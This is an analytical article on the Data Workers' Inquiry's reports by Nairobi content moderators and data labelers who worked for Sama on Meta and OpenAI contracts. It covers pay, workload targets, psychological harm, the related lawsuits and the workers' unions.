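# Nairobi Content Moderators and Data Labelers in the Data Workers' Inquiry

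## The outsourcing chain in Nairobi and how the workers' reports were made

The Data Workers' Inquiry is a research project that pays data labelers and content moderators to investigate their own workplaces and publish what they find. Its first works appeared in July 2024. Ten of the works now on its site are about Nairobi, and most of their authors once worked there for Sama, an outsourcing firm whose clients included Meta, the owner of Facebook, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Several of the authors are Kenyan, and others came to the city from Ethiopia, South Africa and elsewhere.

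Data work is the human labor of producing, labeling, checking or filtering the data that AI systems and platforms use. A data labeler, or annotator, attaches categories or descriptions to text, images, audio or video so that a model can learn from them. A content moderator reviews posts and decides whether they break a platform's rules. The Data Workers' Inquiry's *Our Methodology* classes moderation as a form of labeling because moderators' decisions also become training material for software that detects hate speech. Not all workers accept this grouping. Some Kenyan moderators who took part preferred to call themselves tech workers, and some labelers on online platforms thought moderators had better protections than labelers did.

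### Who controls what

Clients such as Meta and OpenAI pay Sama, a business process outsourcing (BPO) firm, to complete tasks, and Sama employs the workers who do them. For Facebook moderation, Meta wrote the rules and supplied the software, the Single Review Tool (SRT). The SRT sent each moderator a stream of "tickets", each a post, image or video to judge, and recorded the moderator's speed and accuracy. One measure of performance was average handling time, the average time a moderator took per ticket. Sama hired, paid and supervised the moderators and provided counselors.

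The division was less clear in practice. In *Content moderation*, Gebrekidan (2024), a former Facebook moderator, says Sama arranged its shifts around the client's demand for 24-hour coverage, and Meta watched workers' activity directly through the SRT. Gebrekidan thinks clients deliberately hire through intermediaries to avoid being held responsible for harm to the workers. According to Zeale, Meta holds that contractors such as Sama are responsible for day-to-day employment conditions, while Meta audits the contractors and encourages reviewers to raise concerns. Much of the later litigation depends on which of these descriptions a court accepts.

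Leila Janah, an American entrepreneur, founded Sama in 2008 as Samasource. *Sama* means "equal" in Sanskrit, and her stated aim was to offer poor people dignified work instead of aid. Meta first contracted Sama in 2017 to label data and train its AI, work that employed around 1,500 people, according to the Financial Times article *Kenya* (Criddle and Murgia, 2023). Moderation followed in 2019. That February, Facebook announced its first content review center in sub-Saharan Africa, in Nairobi, with Sama as its partner, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

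The moderation contract lasted about four years. In January 2023 Sama announced that it would stop moderating for Facebook in March. TIME reported that the firm blamed the "current economic climate" and expected to lose about 3% of its staff, mostly in Nairobi. Majorel, an outsourcing firm based in Luxembourg, took over the contract. Meta's African moderation later moved to Ghana, which The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) links to the lawsuits in Kenya.

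The accounts of this ending differ on how many moderators lost their jobs and on who ended the contract. Criddle and Murgia give around 200 job losses, while Gebrekidan and Elliott (2023), in the Wired article *Kenya*, give 260. Meta publicly said it respected Sama's decision to leave, but Gebrekidan recalls a meeting at which Sama's managers announced redundancies (in Kenyan law, dismissals because the job has ceased to exist) and told the moderators that Meta had terminated the contract.

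Labeling for Meta continued after the moderators left. It ended or nearly ended in April 2026, when Sama gave notice that it would lay off 1,108 workers in Nairobi because Meta had terminated a major contract. Nzomo (2026), in *Kenya*, says the contract covered both moderation and annotation, although Sama had announced three years earlier that it was leaving moderation.

### The project and its model

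The idea for the Data Workers' Inquiry came from Milagros Miceli, a sociologist and computer scientist in Berlin who had studied data work since 2018 and had grown uneasy about it. In *How We Made Data Workers' Inquiry*, she writes that she had built a career on data workers' stories while their conditions did not change. By mid-2023 she was drafting a proposal with Adio Dinika, a researcher of platform labor in Africa. Camilla Salim Wagner, Laurenz Sachenbacher and Krystal Kauffman, a data worker, joined later. Funders were wary of a project that invited workers to name the companies they worked for. Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), was the first to agree to back it. The other two backers are the Weizenbaum Institute and the Technical University of Berlin, and the German research ministry contributed money.

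The Data Workers' Inquiry scheduled its online launch for 8 July 2024, with works by 15 data workers from Kenya, Venezuela, Syria, Lebanon and Germany. Two of the three workers on the launch panel, Mophat Okinyi and Richard Mathenge, came from the Nairobi group.

The Data Workers' Inquiry is modeled on a questionnaire that Karl Marx published in 1880 for French workers. Marx wrote 100 questions about their working lives because he believed that only workers could describe their conditions with full knowledge and that only they could remedy them. The answers were supposed to yield "exact and positive knowledge" and help workers see themselves as a group that could act. The Berlin organizers kept both aims but let each worker choose a question, with a condensed version of Marx's list as a starting aid. They call this method Workers' Inquiry as a Research Methodology (WIRM) and refer to the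 workers as "community researchers".

### From recruitment to publication

*Methodological Considerations for Centering Workers' Epistemic Authority in AI Research*, a 2025 conference paper by Miceli, Dinika and colleagues, describes the procedure. The organizers recruited mainly through contacts from Miceli's earlier research and required every candidate to be a data worker who was involved in some way in organizing fellow workers. They required organizing experience partly for safety, since people who have it tend to know the risks of speaking out and have others to turn to. After exploratory interviews, recruits went through contracts, consent forms and a discussion of the risks of publication.

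The project then hired them for 50 to 70 hours over two to three months (its website says two to four) at €35 an hour, or roughly €1,750 to €2,450 in all. The rate matches what an entry-level researcher earns at a German university and is more than twenty times the $1.50 an hour that Gebrekidan gives as the basic wage at Sama.

Each community researcher took group training in research methods and had an adviser from the organizing team. The researchers picked their own questions, interviewed or surveyed colleagues, and managed small budgets that could pay interviewees, illustrators and translators. They also chose the format, and many avoided the academic paper because they wanted other workers to read, watch or hear the result. A local lawyer checked each piece before publication for legal risk to its author. Researchers decided whether to use their real names and whether to name the companies,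 and the team could disguise voices, blur images or substitute pseudonyms. The works have an open license so that journalists and teachers can use them without asking a worker to tell the story again.

Botlhokwa Ranta, a South African who moderated for Facebook at Sama, joined the inquiry with three co-workers, but they split into separate projects after their interests differed and there was some conflict. Ranta interviewed migrant women from Sama about abuse and their dependence on work visas. She collected a great deal of material and struggled to turn it into one narrative, so the organizers helped with the structure and brought in a copyeditor. During the interviews, she learned that dismissed migrant workers were stranded in Nairobi with debts and expiring visas. She and the organizers raised money that paid for new passports and tickets home for 11 women.

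Revisiting the women's stories retraumatized Ranta. The organizers then brought in a trauma therapist for her and the other community researchers, and Miceli now says she wishes they had done so earlier. It is surprising that they didn't, since several inquiries were about psychological injury from disturbing material. Miceli also found it hard to make the works readable while keeping the workers' ways of speaking, and writes that "every suggested edit felt like a small betrayal". The organizers had built the project on Marx's ideas, but one community researcher openly supported neoliberal economic policy and criticized socialism. This made the organizers wonder whether they had assumed too much about what workers think.

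### The works from Nairobi

The Data Workers' Inquiry lists the following works by or about data workers in Nairobi. Some of the interviewees live elsewhere in Kenya.

- Fasica Berhane Gebrekidan, formerly a reporter at The Ethiopian Herald, wrote the 2024 report on Facebook moderators' mental health and drug dependency, based on more than 15 colleagues.
- Ranta (2024), in *The Unknown Women of Content Moderation*, made a zine, a small illustrated magazine, about women, mothers and migrants at Sama.
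- Mathenge (2024), in *Data Workers Organizing*, made a documentary film about the conditions that led to the African Content Moderators Union; Dinika traveled to Nairobi to help with the interviews.
- Okinyi (2024), in *Impact of Remotasks' Closure on Kenyan Workers*, recorded audio testimony from people who lost their accounts when Remotasks, an online platform for paid tasks, shut them out in March 2024.
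- Shitawa (2024), in *Click Captives*, drew on labeling jobs at Sama and a second firm, CloudFactory, for a comic that sets the two side by side.
- Malgwi (2025), in *A Mental Health Intervention for Data Workers*, wrote a proposal for a treatment program, as both a former Facebook moderator and a clinical psychologist.
- Kinyua, in *Organizing Across Borders*, a written account from mid-2025, tells how labelers founded the Data Labelers Association (DLA), which she leads.
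- Asia (2025), in *The Emotional Labor Behind AI Intimacy*, wrote an essay about impersonating invented characters in intimate online chats, work he took on because labeling at Sama paid too little; he interviewed seven colleagues.
- Oyange (2026), in *Just Send us Pictures of Your feet*, a report by a former TikTok moderator, uses nine interviews across Kenya to examine the sale of faces and other bodily data for AI training.
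- Aaliyah and Omar (2026), in *From Data Workers to Data Workers*, two content moderators, interviewed the DLA's leaders for a podcast.

### What this kind of evidence can support

Outsiders have few other ways to learn about these workplaces. Moderators and labelers sign confidentiality agreements, and in Dachwitz's interview *The hidden workers behind AI tell their stories*, Miceli described workers who had gone without legal or psychological help because someone told them that seeking it would breach the agreement. Sama kept its Facebook moderators in a separate building behind its main office. Former colleagues could get people to talk about what happened inside, and they knew which questions to ask. For the details of the work (how tickets arrive, how long a shift lasts, how many minutes a worker loses by taking a break), their testimony is about as reliable as testimony can be, and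 readers can compare several accounts.

The reports are much weaker evidence of how common an experience was. Gebrekidan interviewed perhaps one in fifteen of the moderators who lost their jobs in 2023. Her interviewees volunteered, and she changed their names for their safety, so readers cannot contact them or check their accounts against employment records. It isn't clear how relying on volunteers skewed the sample. People with the worst experiences may have been keenest to speak, but Gebrekidan also reports that many found it hard to come forward because they were still ill. The bias from the Inquiry's recruitment rule is clearer, since it admitted only authors who were already organizing for better conditions. By the time the first reports appeared, former moderators were also suing Meta and Sama. Sama has called many of the allegations against it inaccurate or misleading.

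The ten works are also not ten independent samples. Okinyi appears in Mathenge's film, and the two helped build the same workers' organizations. Okinyi, Mathenge, Malgwi, Oyange and another moderator, Sonia Kgomo, also co-authored two academic studies of the industry, *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Kypraiou and colleagues, 2025) and *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues, 2026). The second study used European data protection law to audit the moderators' working conditions, a method that doesn't depend on memory. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, when Malgwi requested her own records, Sama sent some payslips and part of her confidentiality agreement. Facebook, Sama's client, also held data on her, which indicated that Sama had passed it on.

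The organizers don't claim to be neutral. Miceli and colleagues call choices of method "a site of ethical and political commitment", and Miceli argues that academics who profess objectivity have often published workers' pain and given nothing back. Workers, on this view, have "epistemic authority" over their own exploitation because they know it best, so they should decide what to ask and how to interpret the answers. This seems a sound defense of the project's choices about who gets paid, who is named as author and which problems come first. It also explains why people trusted the interviewers.

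But workers' firsthand knowledge of their working day doesn't extend to their employer's motives. Sama used to run a van that brought moderators to work, and stopped in 2022. In Gebrekidan's report, a moderator using the name Ava Theodore says, "I'm not sure if it's a retaliation". A photo caption a few pages later states as fact that the company withdrew the van in retaliation for workers speaking publicly. Establishing the reason would require Sama's internal records or testimony from the managers who made the decision.

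## Facebook moderation at Sama: working conditions and psychological harm

Some Facebook moderators at Sama had expected to work in a call center. A Kenyan who had heard about the job from a friend and an engineering graduate whom an agency had recruited in Addis Ababa both told Gebrekidan this. In *Inside Facebook's African Sweatshop*, an investigation for TIME, Perrigo (2022) found two more, from different countries, who had answered agencies' advertisements for "call center agents". He interviewed more than a dozen current and former Sama employees and read hundreds of pages of emails, payslips and contracts. His article came out two years before Gebrekidan's report, which makes it the best available check on her account.

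Other recruits knew the job title but not what the work involved. One woman in Ranta's zine asked recruiters for details and kept getting the same generic answers. Daniel Motaung, a South African moderator, told Perrigo that he learned what he would be viewing only after he had moved to Kenya and Sama had asked him to sign a confidentiality agreement. Sama replied that it had since made its hiring process "more transparent about what to expect".

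Training lasted three weeks, and moderators told Gebrekidan that the material was much milder than what they saw afterwards. One thought Sama had done this deliberately and had also assigned more pornography and less violence in the early weeks of real work. Easing people in could be good practice, but only if they know what is coming.

### A shift at 50 seconds a ticket

The earliest of the four shifts ran from 7 a.m. to 4 p.m. Gebrekidan follows a Kenyan moderator she calls Ava Theodore, who got up at 5, took a minibus across the city and had to be logged in to the SRT at exactly 7. She made up any minutes she was late during her breaks, after work or at the weekend. Sama required eight hours of reviewing and allowed one hour for breakfast, lunch and the toilet. Moderators could not browse the internet or talk to colleagues while reviewing, and supervisors walked the floor under security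 cameras. Music played from four speakers, and the steel roof made the room very hot.

Theodore says she had to decide every ticket within 50 seconds, which works out to 576 tickets in an eight-hour shift. Perrigo arrives at nearly the same number. Employees told him that the target could fall to 36 seconds or rise to 70 depending on staffing, which would mean 800 or about 411 tickets a shift. He describes the target as a weekly average, so a moderator could spend longer on a hard ticket and then hurry through others. Under Facebook's guidelines, moderators were also to watch only the first 15 seconds of a video if nothing looked suspicious.

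Meta's spokesperson said the company asks contractors to encourage moderators to take as much time as they need, and that the 15-second rule saved moderators from wasting time on long, harmless videos. Sama did not answer Perrigo's questions about targets, but it said it capped moderators' working week at 37.4 hours. Moderators replied that this counted only time logged in to Facebook's system. Even with a 37.4-hour week, an average of 50 seconds per ticket works out to almost 540 tickets a day. Perrigo saw performance reviews that measured moderators against the targets, so it is doubtful that they could take as much time as they needed.

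Moderators whose accuracy fell below 90% lost a quarterly bonus of $100 before tax. Perrigo reports a lower target of 84%, which team leaders used to identify underperformance, so the two figures may describe different rules. A senior reviewer rechecked some decisions, and a moderator who removed the right post for the wrong reason still lost marks.

Meta points out that moderators can blur images or turn them black and white, but these scores gave people a reason not to use those protective tools. One of Perrigo's sources avoided them because a mistake would count against him. A South African moderator told Gebrekidan that she had to remove the blur anyway to make a decision.

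### Breaks, counselors and pay

According to Gebrekidan, moderators were entitled to a 20-minute "wellness break" twice a week but had to beg for it in a group chat. Theodore says Sama cut this to once a week in retaliation for TIME's article. Perrigo reports a larger entitlement of at least an hour a week, but he also heard about moderators begging for breaks. A former Sama counselor supported the moderators' account, telling him that managers decided who could take a break and repeatedly refused requests because of productivity.

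The moderators' complaints about the counselors are harder to check, because Gebrekidan includes no reply from a counselor and no record of their qualifications. Gebrekidan's interviewees call the counselors unqualified, say they passed private conversations to management, and say they were told they would get used to the content. A Ugandan moderator recalls counselors recommending sex for stress. Most of the moderators Perrigo interviewed also distrusted the counselors, and counseling is of little use to people who distrust it, even if their suspicions are wrong.

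Sama told TIME that it invested heavily in wellness programs and had improved its mental health procedures after employees raised concerns in 2019. Meta said it required its contractors to provide "industry-leading pay, benefits and support". After TIME published its article, Sama called the article's account of pay and employee mental health false and misleading, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre.

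Gebrekidan says the basic wage of $1.50 an hour came to about 40,000 Kenyan shillings a month after tax and rose to 60,000 after the article. TIME reported the same increase of 20,000 shillings in March 2022, but said it brought the lowest take-home pay to about 50,000 shillings ($439), or $2.20 an hour. Gebrekidan's monthly figures are probably pre-tax, since Perrigo saw payslips of foreign moderators who already earned 60,000 before tax and took home about $440.

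A human resources director at Sama told staff that the raise would have happened without the article, which had appeared two weeks earlier. Sama also said it paid moderators three times the Kenyan minimum wage. Workers instead compared their pay with that of Facebook's outsourced moderators in the United States, who typically started at $18 an hour. In 2018, Sama's founder had defended local pay levels by saying that much higher wages would distort the labor market. The moderators told Perrigo that their pay covered basic living costs but left nothing to save, which was also why many felt unable to quit.

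### Moderating the Tigray war

In November 2020, war broke out between Ethiopia's government and the leaders of Tigray, a region in the north. Gebrekidan reports that Sama hired its first eight speakers of Tigrinya, the region's main language, in March 2021, and twelve more in 2022. She writes that the first group arrived "a year after the war started", but it was four months. She also dates Motaung's attempted strike to 2020, although Perrigo quotes a dismissal letter from August 2019. These errors don't cast much doubt on what she saw herself, but the first matters to her charge that Meta acted too slowly, because four months without a Tigrinya moderator at Sama is bad and a year would be far worse.

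Most of the Tigrinya moderators were refugees. One, whom Gebrekidan calls Arsema Araya, had fled Mekelle, Tigray's capital, during air strikes and lost contact with her parents. She heard about the job roughly two weeks after reaching Nairobi. The government had cut off Tigray's telephones and internet, so she and her colleagues reviewed footage of massacres without knowing whether their families were alive. In *Mental Health In Content Moderation*, Gebrekidan, writing as Berhane, describes her own months of watching videos of bombings and wondering if her parents had survived.

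Sama put the Tigrinya and Amharic moderators, about 38 people, on one team, although many came from communities on opposite sides of the war. Every two weeks they met to discuss tickets they had disagreed on. Managers could not resolve some of these arguments, which were often about what counted as hate speech. According to Gebrekidan's interviewees, team leaders refused requests for wellness breaks, saying the team was taking too many.

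Meta defends its worldwide network of moderation sites partly by saying that reviewers need to know the local language and culture. This is true, but here it meant that the people best able to judge the footage were also among those it was most likely to hurt. That risk was a reason to give them more leave and better care than other teams, but they say they got less leave and worse care.

### Migrant women and the journey home

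The eight women in Ranta's zine came from South Africa, Uganda and Namibia, and much of the harm they describe came from their working conditions rather than the content they moderated. When Ranta had complications in pregnancy, her doctor advised 14 days of rest, but Sama had her working from home after three days. Another South African, who appears under the name Nontokozo Dlamini, worked rotating night shifts and had to leave her five-month-old son with a nanny she barely knew.

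A third woman told Ranta that a colleague had raped her and another moderator. She says managers wanted to handle the matter internally, and that Sama gave her time off and one session with a professional psychologist only after her parents threatened to involve their embassy.

When the moderation contract ended in 2023, Sama offered Dlamini 150,000 shillings in severance, less than $1,000. Ranta says the company would not buy flights for foreign workers unless they accepted its terms, and that it ignored court orders to keep paying the moderators and provide mental health care. So the fundraiser for the 11 stranded women had to cover their tickets home.

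### The harms and the diagnoses

Gebrekidan's interviewees describe insomnia, panic attacks, depression and a fear of traveling by road. Several withdrew from their families or found that sexual content had damaged their relationships. Some drank heavily or took drugs to get through the work. She lists codeine and benzodiazepines, which can cause dependence, but also common antidepressants such as fluoxetine, so some of what she calls drug dependency may have been ordinary treatment. She also reports that colleagues saved a South African moderator who attempted suicide. Sama took him to hospital and soon sent him home, then told staff about it at a meeting and begged them not to speak to anyone outside.

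In 2023, moderators in Nairobi gave similar accounts of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), insomnia and suicidal thoughts to a reporter for Coda Story, an online magazine. In December 2024, lawyers for 185 former moderators filed psychiatric reports in their case against Meta and Sama. *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say* (Stockwell, 2024) reports that Ian Kanyanya, the head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi, assessed the 144 claimants who volunteered. More than 140 received a diagnosis of PTSD or another condition.

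Kanyanya classed the PTSD of about 117 of those 144 people as severe, which is the source of the widely quoted figure of 81%. The figure applies only to those 144 people, not to all Facebook moderators or even all the claimants. If none of the 41 claimants who stayed away had severe PTSD, the share among the 185 would be 63%, which is still very high. In *The human cost of keeping social media clean*, Odongo (2026), who worked from court records, gives the category as "severe or extremely severe" and also reports that at least 40 of the moderators were misusing alcohol, drugs or medication.

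According to The Citizen's *PTSD, depression and anxiety*, Kanyanya examined the moderators about a year after they had stopped the work and relied on their own accounts of it. Many cried during the sessions. None of these three news reports names the test he used, so readers cannot tell what threshold he set between moderate and severe.

The medical reports were also prepared for litigation in which each claimant is seeking 50 million shillings for mental distress, which gives claimants a reason to emphasize their symptoms. A hospital psychiatrist's sworn opinion shouldn't be dismissed for that reason, but an assessment by a court-appointed doctor would carry more weight. Meta declined to comment on the reports because of the case, but said its contracts with outsourcing firms set out expectations about counseling, training and pay. Sama did not respond to Stockwell or Odongo.

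### "Beyond Content Exposure"

*Beyond Content Exposure* (Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a later study with no direct connection to the damages claim, surveyed 134 moderators across Africa and interviewed 15 of them. The study is not independent of the Data Workers' Inquiry, because Malgwi, Gebrekidan, Miceli and Dinika are among its co-authors. It recruited participants through moderators' own online groups, and some of the 49 former Meta moderators who took part may well be claimants.

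The survey used two standard questionnaires, neither of which can diagnose PTSD. CORE-10 has ten questions about distress in the past week, each scored from 0 to 4, and a total above 20 indicates moderate-to-severe distress. SWEMWBS measures positive well-being on a scale from 7 to 35, where a higher score is better.

| Group | Average CORE-10 score | Share with moderate-to-severe or severe distress |
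|---|---|---|
| All 134 African moderators | 21.9 | 55% |
| Former Meta moderators (49) | 25.9 | 78% |
| Former TikTok moderators (34) | 21.1 | 47% |
| Current TikTok moderators (44) | 17.2 | 32% |

Abdelkadir and colleagues at one point apply the 47% figure to TikTok moderators in general, but by their own counts it applies to former moderators. They did not recruit current Meta moderators because they feared that taking part would expose the moderators to scrutiny at work.

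The average distress score in the general population is 9.9. Abdelkadir and colleagues also made a closer comparison, using a 2025 survey by Spence and DeMarco in which 160 moderators in Asia, Europe and the Americas averaged 10.7. The African moderators also had lower well-being, scoring 19.8 compared with 22.7 for the international group. The gap in distress is partly because the African sample included many former moderators, who were worse off than current ones. But the current TikTok moderators alone still scored 6.5 points higher for distress than the international group.

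The title refers to the argument that working conditions, as well as disturbing content, cause the distress. Most of the evidence for this comes from interviews with 15 people, all of whom found their employers' wellness programs unhelpful. They described leaked counseling sessions, expired work permits and low pay. People who had worked for other outsourcing firms made the same complaints, which suggests that the problems were not limited to Sama. The survey did not measure pay, breaks or the quality of counseling, so it cannot show how much each contributed to the distress.

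### What caused the distress

Kanyanya concluded that Facebook moderation was the primary cause of his patients' conditions. However, neither he nor Abdelkadir and colleagues had a comparison group of similar people who had not moderated content, or measurements from before the moderators started. The international survey can't serve as a comparison because its participants were also moderators and lived in very different circumstances.

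The workers' own stories include other causes of distress. Araya already had nightmares about the war when she arrived in Nairobi. The Kenyan moderator who blames footage of crashes for his fear of roads had also been in three road accidents. Ranta had a history of depression. Nearly all the Meta moderators had lost their jobs, many far from home. In the survey, former moderators who had found other work scored about four points lower on distress than those who hadn't. Unemployment could therefore explain some of the difference between former and current moderators, which Abdelkadir and colleagues see as a sign of lasting harm. The most distressed people may also have been the most likely to leave.

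There is also good reason to think the content harmed moderators. Many symptoms closely match what they saw. Moderators have flashbacks to particular tickets, and four claimants developed a fear of clustered holes after seeing decomposing bodies. In the survey, distress scores rose by about 0.9 points for each step on a seven-step scale of exposure frequency, even after the researchers allowed for length of service and employment. This correlation is only suggestive, because distressed people may remember more exposure.

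Facebook had reason to take the risk seriously well before the redundancies. In 2020 it agreed to pay American moderators $52 million after a lawsuit over psychological harm. Perrigo reports that many moderators at another contractor in the United States and Europe had to sign a form acknowledging that they might develop PTSD, while Sama's moderators said nobody had asked them to sign one.

The work very likely injured many of these people, but no one yet knows how much of their present distress comes from the content and how much from the targets, the war or the loss of their jobs. Sama's data labelers would make a useful comparison group because they worked for the same firm in the same city, although some of them also handled disturbing text and video.

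Berhane writes that most of the moderators who had psychological evaluations were prescribed antidepressants or anti-anxiety drugs but could not afford regular psychotherapy. Sama gave departing employees one more month of access to its counselors, whom many of them distrusted. One former Meta moderator who had returned to South Africa told Abdelkadir and colleagues that she was given only a Kenyan telephone number, which she couldn't afford to call.

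In 2025, Malgwi proposed a program that could expand to reach many data workers and would include group sessions led by moderators. Participants could get support without going through the employer's counselors or having to explain the job to each other. The groups would not replace specialist care, and the moderators Abdelkadir and colleagues interviewed also wanted independent therapists trained in trauma, and support for six to twelve months after leaving the job. Malgwi wants the industry to work with clinicians and data workers to provide the care.

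## Data labeling for OpenAI and Meta, and the workers' associations

Like Sama's moderators, some of its data labelers dealt with disturbing material. Starting in November 2021, about three dozen labelers in Nairobi read descriptions of child sexual abuse, murder and torture so that OpenAI could train software to recognize such text. Perrigo (2023) described the project in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, published in TIME less than two months after ChatGPT's release. He interviewed four of the workers, whom he did not name, and read hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips.

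OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-3, had learned from hundreds of billions of words taken from the internet, and it was prone to violent, sexist and racist remarks. Cleaning that much text by hand would have taken hundreds of people decades. OpenAI instead sent Sama tens of thousands of passages for workers to sort by type of harm. It used their labels to train a classifier, a program that learns from examples how to categorize unlabeled text.

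Developers can use a classifier of this kind to remove harmful passages from training data and to block a chatbot's harmful answers before users see them. OpenAI confirmed that the Nairobi workers had contributed to both uses.

The classifier learns the labelers' mistakes along with their good judgments, and some passages were hard to judge. One worker asked OpenAI how to label a story that began with a rape and later left the victim's consent unclear, but the document containing her question shows no reply.

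### The OpenAI contract

OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama in late 2021, worth about $200,000 in total, compared with $3.9 million for Sama's moderation contract with Facebook. The workers worked in three teams, one each for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, and the workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. Most were junior labelers with a basic salary of 21,000 shillings ($170) a month, a bonus of about $70 for handling explicit content, and commission for speed and accuracy.

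Sama told Perrigo that workers could earn between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour after tax, but would not say which jobs paid the most. It also said the $12.50 rate had to cover infrastructure, benefits and the salaries of team leaders and quality analysts. The gap between that rate and the workers' pay therefore shouldn't be read as Sama's profit. The pay was still low by local standards, as the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour.

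Sama and the workers disagree more about the workload. Three workers said Sama expected them to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, and the passages ran from about 100 words to well over 1,000. Sama said the figure was 70. That works out to two to four minutes per passage by the workers' count and almost eight by Sama's. OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets.

All four workers said the job had scarred them mentally, and one had recurring visions of a scene he had read. They called the counseling sessions rare and unhelpful, and two said Sama offered them only group sessions. Sama replied that workers could see licensed therapists at any time, individually or in groups. OpenAI said it had understood that workers could refuse any task without penalty and that their exposure to explicit content would be limited.

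Sama ended the work in early 2022, eight months ahead of schedule. That February it had begun a separate pilot to collect sexual and violent images for OpenAI, and had delivered 1,400 of them for $787.50. A billing document listed some under OpenAI's category for child sexual abuse. Sama says that OpenAI added instructions about illegal content after the pilot began, and that Sama canceled all its OpenAI projects after its East African staff objected. OpenAI says it never wanted such images, blames a miscommunication, and says it did not open them.

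Managers gave the four workers a different reason, blaming TIME's investigation of Facebook moderation. On 17 February, three days after that article appeared, Sama's chief executive told senior colleagues that the OpenAI work would wind down. The timing fits the workers' account, but the image pilot was under way in the same month, so both may have played a part. Most of the labelers moved to lower-paid work without the $70 bonus, and others lost their jobs. One recalled telling managers that the work, however unpleasant, was how they supported their families.

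Mathenge and Okinyi, who later helped found the moderators' union, worked in this part of Sama's business. Mathenge was an annotator and team lead there for two years. In 2023 Tech Policy Press interviewed him, Oyange and Kgomo as moderators who had worked on TikTok, Meta and OpenAI. Oyange worked on TikTok and Kgomo on Facebook, which implies that Mathenge worked on OpenAI. Okinyi was a labeler and quality analyst at Sama from 2019 to 2022, according to Pidoux and colleagues. On the OpenAI project, quality analysts checked the junior labelers' work. Neither man's own inquiry is about the project, but Mathenge says that data workers in general are "used and dumped, and their lives are left worse off".

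### Playing a lover, selling a face

While labeling data for Meta at Sama, Asia took on online chat work, mainly for a company called New Media Services. The job was advertised as "text chat operator", but Asia writes in *The Quiet Cost of Emotional Labor* (2025) that he posed as three to five people at a time, both men and women, for paying customers.

The company paid $0.05 per message, and each message had to reach a minimum length. Several operators shared a persona across shifts, so Asia had to read the earlier messages quickly and carry on without the customer noticing the change of operator. He could not refuse a conversation. A confidentiality agreement forbade him to tell his wife what he did, and she believed he was repairing servers. One colleague told him that the job had ended a relationship and that the partner had left with their two-year-old son.

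In the preface, Asia writes that companies had him impersonate and train AI companions, chatbots that simulate a friend or lover. Later he presents this as a suspicion. Customers sometimes asked whether he was real, and the platform recorded his messages and measured which ones kept people talking. But an ordinary paid chat company would also need records so that one operator could take over a conversation from another, and would want to know what kept customers paying. New Media Services never told him how it used the messages. His account is therefore weak evidence that the work trained a chatbot, though it is good evidence about the chat work itself.

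Oyange became interested in the sale of bodily data when he saw his cousin, a college student, smiling, frowning and tilting his head at a webcam for a small fee. One person he interviewed had received a request for photographs of his feet, another sold pictures of his face from different angles for cents, and a woman documented her child's sleep. In his summary, Oyange does not tie these cases to Sama or any other single firm.

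Labeling other people's photographs takes workers' time, but workers who sell images of their own faces also give up some control over who can identify them later. The sleeping child could not consent to the sale. Oyange found that companies generally refused people's requests to see their data unless they faced legal pressure. He qualified as a data protection officer and founded the Data Safety Alliance to teach workers about their rights.

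### Video from Meta's smart glasses

When Sama stopped doing moderation and text labeling in 2023, it said it would concentrate on computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images and video. For one project, its workers annotated video, images and speech so that the AI assistant in Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses could interpret what the glasses recorded. Meta sold more than seven million pairs in 2025, according to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw*.

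In February 2026 the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten, with Naipanoi Lepapa, a freelance journalist in Kenya, published accounts from anonymous Sama workers. Ars Technica's *Meta Cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex* (2026) credits them with the story. The workers said they had watched people undressing, using the toilet and having sex. "We see everything, from living rooms to naked bodies," one said, in a quotation that NDTV reprinted. Meta said it filtered material before contractors saw it, for example by blurring faces, though this would not have hidden the scenes the workers described.

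Less than two months later, Meta ended the contract. On 16 April, Sama issued a redundancy notice covering more than four times as many people as the 2023 moderation layoffs. Booth (2026) reports in *Kenyan firm sacks more than 1,000 workers after losing Meta contract* that the workers had six days' notice. Sama said it had tried to persuade Meta to stay. Its country lead, Annepeace Alwala, told Capital FM that client programs routinely change in the industry (*Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit*, 2026).

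Meta gave a harsher explanation, saying that Sama did not "meet our standards". Sama replied that Meta had never notified it of any failure. Naftali Wambalo, a co-founder of the Africa Tech Workers Movement, said Meta was retaliating against the workers for speaking out. The Next Web reports that Meta has not responded to the accusation.

When Sama announced the redundancies, neither company would say whether the work ending was the glasses project, as Tech-ish pointed out. Meta later said that it had paused its work with Sama to look into the workers' concerns and then ended the contract, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta Cuts Off 1,000 Kenyan Contractors*. By Meta's own account, the press reports prompted the review that came before the termination. This makes it hard to believe that the reports and the termination were unrelated, though it doesn't establish that Meta meant to punish anyone.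 Outsiders can't judge Meta's explanation unless Meta says which standards Sama failed and when it noticed.

### The African Content Moderators Union

On 1 May 2023, more than 150 moderators who had worked on Facebook, TikTok or ChatGPT met at the Mövenpick Hotel in Nairobi and voted to register the African Content Moderators Union (ACMU). A committee of six former employees had organized the vote, according to Nonprofit Quarterly. Motaung, whom Sama had dismissed in 2019, helped set up the union. Context's *Mental trauma* reported that the union had about 400 members by October. Organizers told The Japan Times (2023) that some feared losing their jobs if their employers found out.

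Mathenge hoped that his documentary would encourage data workers elsewhere to form unions. In it, he speaks with Okinyi and two other former Sama workers, Kings and Maureen, who had done both annotation and moderation. The demands include living wages, transparent pay, training, chances of promotion and a role for unions. Mathenge also asks for performance-based incentives, although Facebook moderators complained that bonuses for accuracy and targets for speed had made their work worse. He may want fairer bonuses rather than more of them.

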